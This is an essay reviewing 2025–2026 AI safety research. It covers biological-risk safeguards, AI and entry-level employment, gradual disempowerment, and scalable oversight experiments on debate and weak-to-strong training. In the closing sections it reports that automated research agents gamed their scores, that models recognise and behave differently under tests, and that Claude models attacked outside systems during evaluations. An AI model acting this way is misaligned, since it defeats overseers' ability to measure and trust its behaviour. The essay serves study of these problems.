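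These conclusions are compatible with the laboratory trial because Anthropic's evidence is about newer models, and mostly about people with doctorates. The trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, four months before Mythos 5 came out. Models already do very well on written tests. Mythos 5 scored 56% on one set of virology questions, on which experts average 22%. Repeating the trial with current models and several hundred novices would therefore be far more informative than another written test.

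### Safeguards and who checks them

The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic released its June model as Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and as Fable 5 for everyone else. When a classifier detects a risky biological question to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft.

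This hinders ordinary biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range of biological questions that trigger the switch as sometimes comically broad. Anthropic admits that it prioritised catching dangerous requests over precision so that it could launch sooner. It offers legitimate researchers access to the unrestricted model after vetting them. OpenAI also uses trusted access, and its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, begun in May 2026, that helps approved developers build defences against pandemics. Better defences would help against any outbreak, including one caused with help from a model that has no classifier.

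Classifiers offer no protection once someone has the model's weights. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that tried hard would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it does not believe such states are prioritizing this.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and one of its officers makes the final decision, so outsiders have less influence on these judgements than the number of names in the cards might suggest. The consultancy Deloitte ran a panel of specialists for the June card, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to build several tests, and independent experts graded some of the exercises. In its review of the September decision, MCNAIR criticises the dependence on evaluations that need a lot of expert labour. Such evaluations are hard for others to repeat. The laboratory trial is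 better evidence in this respect, because its main measure was made public in advance and its assessors were blinded. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the design.

### The charge of speculation and self-interest

Critics can fairly say that companies are restricting useful research because of attacks that have never happened. OpenAI tries to limit the speculation by tracking a danger only if it has a plausible path to severe harm and tests can measure the relevant ability. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argues that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. This argument is persuasive for biological weapons,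 because the only conclusive proof that a model can help a novice carry out an attack would be an attack, and safeguards added afterwards would not help its victims.

That reply supports precautions in general, but it cannot show that any particular threshold is right. A company could use it to justify almost any restriction. The safeguard against this is evidence that could weaken the case for a restriction, as the laboratory trial's main result did.

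The suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because a company may gain by exaggerating how powerful its product is. The safeguards on Fable 5 also block work on building rival frontier models, and Mowshowitz notes that one can read this as more a competitive measure than a safety one. The biological classifiers are weaker evidence of self-interest, since they turn away paying customers.

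Companies also have a reason to understate danger, because crossing a threshold brings costs and delays. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded CB-2. The threshold used to cover assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its June finding that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and improve their chances sounds much closer to the old wording than to the new. The new wording may well describe the real bottleneck better, but Anthropic benefits from it, wrote it, and then judged its own model against it. Mowshowitz agreed with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process behind such decisions was breaking down.

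Laws now give outsiders some influence over the process. Anthropic says it maintains a separate framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise lists biological and chemical weapons among the risks it covers. An independent body that could set the thresholds, or at least repeat the tests, would answer the charge of self-interest more fully. It would still have to decide before the best evidence was available, since the results of eight weeks of laboratory work took another six months to be published.

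## Entry-level jobs and the gradual loss of human influence

Changes in hiring are easier to measure than the risk of a biological attack, because they show up in payroll records within a month or two. In 2015 Russell and colleagues listed labour economics only among their short-term priorities. Some researchers now think AI's effect on jobs could begin a much longer process, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture until they can no longer regain it. The evidence so far covers only the start of that process, and mostly concerns people looking for their first professional job.

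### What payroll records show

The most detailed figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses anonymised records from the American payroll company ADP. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI. Exposure is an estimate of how much of the work language models could take over or speed up.

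Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. With data up to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

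The 19% is a relative figure, and growth in other occupations offset most of the loss. Of every 100 jobs that this age group held in November 2022, about 57 were in the exposed occupations. By June 2026, those 57 had fallen to about 51, while the other 43 had grown to about 47, so the group's total employment fell by only 2%. Employment in every older group grew, however. Across the whole sample, employment rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

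Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests that hand over a task from requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in jobs where people mainly handed tasks over, but not in jobs where they mainly asked for help. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff.

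Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in a second set of official data, US administrative records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which slightly weakens the AI explanation, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that quickly.

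### How far the figures support a role for AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed, and one rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. After adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, almost the same as without the adjustment.

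Adjusting for education made a larger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate fell from 18 points to 9. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. Adjusting for education removes a distortion if the pandemic damaged young graduates' skills, but it removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure if AI is best at what universities teach.

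The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and some of their later decline was only a return to normal. But their relative position was roughly back to its earlier level by November 2022, and it kept falling for more than three years after that.

The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is also much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the 95% interval runs from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but different ones for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than average, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside the sample. These limits mean the 19% figure can't be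 applied to the whole American economy.

### New graduates in the summer of 2026

If young people were losing access to work altogether, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for such a rise using the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. They compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, because graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

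Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate was 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, which is within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for earlier summers since 2022. The rate also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom official figures leave out.

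This is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, but not in an exposed occupation. The survey is also small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy for narrow groups of young workers. The lack of a significant rise therefore does not rule out a modest one, but it is evidence against claims that AI has already shut graduates out of work.

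### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work may account for much of the decline in junior hiring. They analysed 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They start from the overlap between occupations exposed to AI and those suited to working from home. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both put occupations in the same order.

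Taken separately, remote-work exposure and AI exposure each predicted a similar decline, with the junior share of hires falling by around 5 percentage points by 2025 in an occupation two standard deviations higher on either scale. When Lambert and Schindler put both into one model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Their model of a firm shows why remote work could have this effect. The value of a junior employee to the firm is

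V_J = (p − w + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ)

where p is what the junior adds to output after subtracting the time seniors spend on supervision, w is the wage, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior, r is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose p exceeds w by $1,000 a year, V_S is $20,000, λ is 0.25, r is 0.05 and δ is 0.2. The junior is then worth $12,000. If supervision at a distance uses up the $1,000 and slower learning reduces λ to 0.15, the value falls to $7,500. AI could also lower p, by doing the junior's tasks more cheaply. A fall in junior hiring therefore does not by itself reveal the cause.

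Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their figures for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, and the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and a data company's classification of seniority, whereas payroll records give a worker's age.

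Other research suggests that remote work is also a factor. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics notes that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely, and concludes that remote work contributed meaningfully to the rise. Fairlie and Wu found some relationship between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and how suitable an occupation is for remote work.

### What would separate the explanations

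The most informative occupations are those where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ. Bank tellers and receptionists do work that AI could take over, but they cannot do it from home. Family therapists can work remotely, and their exposure to AI is relatively low. If AI is the main cause, hiring of young tellers should fall while hiring of young therapists holds up. If remote work is the main cause, the reverse should happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that people cannot do from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI. This favours the AI explanation, although few occupations are both exposed to AI and impossible to do from home.

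People disagree about when the decline began. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, dates it to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler themselves describe a clear break in late 2022. The later trend is more informative. If remote work were the whole cause, the gap should level off once working arrangements settle, whereas AI's effect should grow as models improve. The gap widened between July 2025 and June 2026, a period that Lambert and Schindler's data only partly cover. But it could also have widened because firms were slow to notice that remote juniors learn less, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

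Records of what firms did would be better than estimates of exposure. Lambert and Schindler found that junior hiring fell more at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 than at similar firms that had not. No data on that scale exist for firms' use of AI, and firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. In the cleanest test, a large employer would give AI tools to randomly chosen departments and compare their later hiring with hiring in the other departments.

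Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable conclusion is that fewer young people are entering occupations exposed to AI, that remote work explains some of this decline, and that AI probably explains a growing part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the early evidence mixed and cites national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on total employment.

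### From lost jobs to lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever sought power and there was no sudden event, such as an attack or a machine escaping control. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve such an event.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers, and customers who have earned money to spend. A government needs taxes and enough public consent to function. Even brutal regimes have depended on human labour, and they eventually collapse if they fail to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of what keeps institutions aligned with human interests,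 and that people overlook it because they have never seen institutions without it.

AI could remove this dependence on people. Firms that keep humans in charge of every decision would lose to faster and cheaper competitors. Once wages are no longer households' main source of income, people have less to spend, and production follows their wishes less closely. Strikes are less effective when machines can do the strikers' work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to ensure that its citizens are represented. AI systems could also produce much of what people read and watch, and even provide companionship.

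These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. A government with powerful tools of persuasion can make it harder for citizens to organise against it. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but they would be losing political influence at the same time.

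Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share directed by human spending falls from 70% to 10%. People then spend 100 instead of 70, but 90% of the economy serves other ends. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss if it is permanent, because humanity could no longer choose what its resources are for.

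### Which steps have evidence

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Institutions depend on people | Strong. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending |
| AI replaces people in most kinds of work | Weak. Entry-level hiring has fallen in exposed occupations, for disputed reasons, while total employment has grown |
| Institutions that need people less serve them less | Indirect, from history |
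| Economy, state and culture reinforce one another's drift | A plausible mechanism that nobody has measured |
| The loss becomes irreversible | Conjecture |

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, and political scientists have long debated whether governments with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens. Pensioners are a limited counterexample, because most no longer work yet they have considerable political influence in many democracies. They live among workers on whom the state still depends, so their position does not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

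A chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each of the last four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, should give the whole sequence about 24%. An existential catastrophe would then be unlikely, but the risk would still be very large. These percentages are only illustrative, since no existing data could justify a figure for the last two steps.

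### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

This kind of danger is an example of what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls *accumulative* existential risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses. As Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?*, she contrasts this with *decisive* existential risk, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines accumulative loss of control similarly, with a critical event finally triggering the catastrophe.

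A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100, and each year's harms reduce that limit by 5. A financial crisis or cyberattack of size 60 does no lasting damage in the first year, but after nine years the limit is 55 and the same shock causes collapse. Someone who studied only the final shock would miss the earlier harms that made the collapse possible.

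Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Most of these are familiar topics in AI ethics. On her account, a harm that AI causes today can therefore be part of an existential risk, even if it is not existential by itself. Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions allow for this because they separate how advanced a system is from how long its effects last.

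To include a present harm in an accumulative existential risk, researchers would need to show that it persists and that it makes other harms worse or harder to repair. Otherwise almost any social problem could count as existential. If a self-driving car crashes and the manufacturer compensates the victims and corrects the fault, society is about as resilient as before. But if courts jail innocent people because of mistaken risk scores, leaving their families poorer, the effects may build up, particularly if the mistakes also reduce trust in courts.

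The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* needs no final shock, unlike Kasirzadeh's, but both assume that damage builds up faster than people repair it. In the simple model, a society that restored 5 points of resilience each year would stay at 100 indefinitely.

### Could people keep their influence?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to this assumption. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, real people would notice what was happening, interpret it in different ways and organise. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology may open a door but people decide whether to go through it.

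Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice their loss of influence and stop it. They answer that people might try, but that growing economic power would help companies shape both policy and public opinion. This explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička is right that the scenarios need an account of conflict. He doesn't expect conflict to be harmless, and suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social upheaval before such AI exists.

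Earlier automation is another reason for doubt, because labour's share of US income stayed near 60% for over a century even as looms, washing machines and calculators replaced a great deal of human work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each of those machines took over a narrow task, so workers could move to more complex ones. Someone still has to decide which sum to do on a calculator, whereas AI may eventually decide that as well. Their reply is convincing if AI comes to match people at nearly all intellectual work, but much less so if it doesn't. So far the payroll data look more like earlier automation, since experienced workers have kept their jobs. But if firms stop training juniors because they expect AI to improve, fewer people will gain the experience to do complex work, and firms will have more reason to use AI for it.

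Ownership could also preserve influence, because people who own shares in AI companies would receive income without working and have a legal right to a say in what those companies do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people well off, but they doubt that this would preserve control, because AI systems would make more and more decisions, too quickly and on too large a scale for owners to supervise. Legal rights can also change. Governments have seized property and revoked rights even when they needed people's labour.

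### Research and proposals

Labour statistics are the most developed part of this research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly indicators from the ADP data so others can see whether the gap among young workers keeps widening. They say researchers would ideally have frequent records of every job, with the worker's age and occupation. These records would show whether young people missing from large firms have found work at small ones.

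Relative disempowerment would not show up in employment figures, because people could be comfortably employed while making fewer of the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how much influence people have lost. Their argument suggests some measures that statisticians could already calculate, such as labour's share of income, household spending as a share of the economy, and the share of government revenue that comes from wages. A steady fall in all three would support their theory, and stable figures despite widespread use of AI would count against it. Influence over culture is harder to measure, because knowing what share of articles or videos AI produces would not tell us who decided what they should say.

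Taxing AI profits and paying the proceeds to everyone would address the loss of income, but it could further weaken citizens' political influence, since a government funded by those taxes depends less on them. Giving people shares in AI companies would avoid making the government their only source of income. The shares would need to carry votes, and the law would have to stop a few investors from buying them all. Stronger political rights, such as constitutional limits on what a government may delegate to AI, would protect influence that does not depend on work. Citizens would have more leverage to win these rights while the state still relies on their labour.

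None of this is a tested remedy. Kulveit and colleagues state that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough. A company could have perfectly obedient AI and still use it to replace its workers and lobby against their interests. Requiring a human to approve important decisions would help only if that person could judge the AI's proposals.

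## Supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors

People who train an AI system or approve its proposals have to be able to judge what it produces. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers can also learn their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so they could not reliably reward the assistant for getting it right.

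Suppose a judge repeatedly compares a sound answer with a plausible wrong one. If she picks the sound answer 90% of the time, training pushes the model towards sound answers. If she picks it 50% of the time, the model learns nothing about soundness from her choices. If the wrong answers appeal to her and she picks the sound one only 40% of the time, training makes the model worse while her approval of it rises. This can happen without the model intending to deceive her. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human judgements may have no notion of truth separate from the answers people say are best.

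Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, after one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. It looks for ways a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a stronger system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposals, including models that criticise their own answers and pairs of models that debate each other. The full problem arises when AI outperforms people at most of the skills a task requires. That is a long-term challenge, so researchers study it with stand-ins.

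One stand-in is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. A model might know more medicine than most laypeople but less than a good doctor. Laypeople try to get reliable answers from it using the method researchers want to test, and doctors then mark the results. The method has largely succeeded if the laypeople's answers are nearly as good as the doctors'. The two best-known experiments adapted this idea. One hid information from the judges, and the other replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. Both used models that are now several generations old.

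### Two models argue before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. Debate can produce true answers if lies are harder to defend than to expose. The judge only has to follow the argument, not find the answer herself. In an example from Irving and Askell, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, two points the traveller might not have thought of.

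Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. In each of three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words and quote from the story. A program marked quotations that matched the text as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI adviser that argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time.

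| Share of correct verdicts | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Guessing would score 50%, so consultancy barely helped the model judges, whereas debate helped both model and human judges considerably. Model judges who could read the story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues did not test people who could read the story, but such readers had scored 89% on questions of this kind in earlier work. Human judges of debates therefore did almost as well as human readers.

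The most encouraging result was that making the AI systems more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy in debates. The researchers had each system write several arguments and kept the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. This improved the systems' defence of right answers more than their defence of wrong ones. With a single adviser, the same method lowered the judge's accuracy, much as optimising against a reward model eventually makes answers worse. When there is an opponent, optimising for persuasiveness seems to favour correct answers, at least when the judge can check quotations.

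Verified quotations matter because without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. The results also depend on the debate format and the debaters' skill. Earlier trials with only one or two turns of argument did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a previous study with AI debaters found no benefit. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause of error was a weak case from the honest side, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

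Debate could also fail when an argument is too long to check. Suppose a dishonest debater offers a proof with 100 steps, each of which looks 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only about 37%, yet the honest debater may be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites mathematical work from 2025 on when debate still works against such arguments. A three-round debate about a short story is a poor test of this problem, since one good quotation can settle the debate.

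### Why AI safety asked for social scientists

Whether debate works depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who corrects her biases when someone points them out could reach better conclusions than she would alone, but one who welcomes arguments that flatter her biases would teach the debaters to supply more of them. Debate might lead towards the truth when judges are above some threshold of ability and away from it when they are below, and nobody knew whether people were above the threshold. Irving and Askell admitted that the threshold was only an intuition and that it might differ from question to question.

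This is a question about human psychology, and machine-learning researchers rarely have the training to run careful experiments on people. In 2019, AI also could not hold a real debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell proposed using people in all three roles, so that psychologists and other social scientists could start without waiting for better AI. They announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this work.

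Their own informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can mislead. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge could check only a single pixel per debater. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller areas. But the judge could also ask both debaters to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is hard for a human liar but might be easy for an AI, so the tactic might not work on AI debaters. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who chose the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't correct the misunderstanding because he hadn't noticed it.

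Irving and Askell wanted to know whether researchers can identify good judges, whether training improves them, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals. The last question has no general answer because the effect of grouping depends on how accurate each judge is. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Adding judges therefore helps on questions where people do better than chance and hurts where they do worse. These calculations also assume that the judges are independent, which people who share a bias are not.

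Khan and colleagues later answered some of this for one task. They trained 30 people and kept 21, selecting them by how often they agreed with other judges and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. Supervisors would need this sort of filter when nobody has an answer key. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve the judges' accuracy, although it had seemed to solve the misunderstanding in the computer science debate. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Discarding verdicts in which a judge was less than 75% sure left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. These findings concern reading comprehension, where judges have little reason to prefer one answer. They provide little evidence about moral or political questions, where Irving and Askell most feared that debate would amplify bias.

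### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on a task with correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and a much larger model learned from those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They called this the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

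PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. It would be 0 if the student only copied its teacher and 1 if the student ignored all the teacher's mistakes. By the same formula, debate in Khan and colleagues' study recovered about 0.62 of the gap between model judges with no help and those that had the story.

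A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and only needs to learn which task to do. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 30% of them wrong at random. The simplest rule that fits most of its labels is still whether the reviewer liked the film, and a large model trained on those labels will find that rule. Mistakes with a pattern are more dangerous because the student may learn the pattern too, for example if the teacher marks every long review as favourable.

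The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language problems, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This was the most important of the three tasks because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

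Burns and colleagues also tried to improve the results, but no method worked on every kind of task. One method rewarded the student for trusting its own confident predictions when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language problems from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Training a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, improved results on chess but not on predicting preferences.

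Students also learned their teachers' mistakes if training went on too long. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers. This pattern fits later theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and to training that fits the teacher's labels too closely.

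### Oversight as the gap grows

A single experiment shows how oversight works at one gap between supervisor and system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of success changes as the gap widens. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the overseer's chance of winning is

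P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_o − E_s)/400))

Here E_s is the supervisor's skill at the game and E_o is the opponent's. A supervisor wins half the time against an equal opponent and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the overseer has an advantage in some games. In debate, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. When the supervised system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. These rates were lower for even stronger systems.

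Those figures already allow for a proposal called nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Adding more steps does not always help. In a game that gives the overseer a 200-point advantage when both sides have equal general ability, an overseer directly checking a system 500 points ahead is effectively 300 points behind and succeeds about 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, but both checks have to succeed, and the chance of that is 18%. A second intermediate model raises the success rate of each check to 55% but lowers the chance that all three succeed to 16%.

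Debate did best, but its success rate was still barely above half. Engels and colleagues note that American rules for aircraft require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. Their games are simplified, and they measure general ability using people's votes for the chatbot answers they prefer, so the exact percentages should not be applied to real systems. The difference between the games matters more, since it suggests that the design of an oversight method can matter as much as the size of the gap in ability.

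### AI systems that work on alignment

By 2026 AI agents were doing some of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. Two human researchers first spent seven days adapting the most promising published methods to a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

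The improvement did not carry over fully to other settings. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use, it found no statistically significant gain. The agents also tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Anthropic was able to detect and disqualify such entries because people still understood what the agents had done.

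*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a broader test in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults on tests they had not seen, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

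Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The agents could try about 150 methods per fault and keep the best, whereas the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability did not reject these methods because its samples were too small to confirm a drop of that size. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods reported as best.

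In one part of the study, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to the problem of supervising a more capable system than teaching a small model is. But the two models were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on a general index, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervision across a large gap.

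Every fault in the study also had a test that could show whether a remedy worked. Scalable oversight has no such test, so Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions. On problems that only human judgement can assess, people could miss an automated researcher's mistakes because they know less than it does, which is also why they needed its help.

### Signs that the problem has begun

Supervisors already face some of this difficulty, even though AI does not yet outperform people at most work. METR's investigators needed one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to help them read the transcripts. Two other developments affect the evidence that supervisors rely on.

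One difficulty is that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, and OpenAI reported this in September 2025, and Vohra and Ravikiran saw it in their hiring audits. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The tests will then show misbehaviour in only 2% of cases. When Chen and colleagues worked on larger models, they rejected any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated, because training might otherwise have raised the score without improving the model.

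Tests can also miss problems for other reasons. After Claude models attacked outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. It has added tests for this behaviour, including one that gives the model an impossible task, but says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

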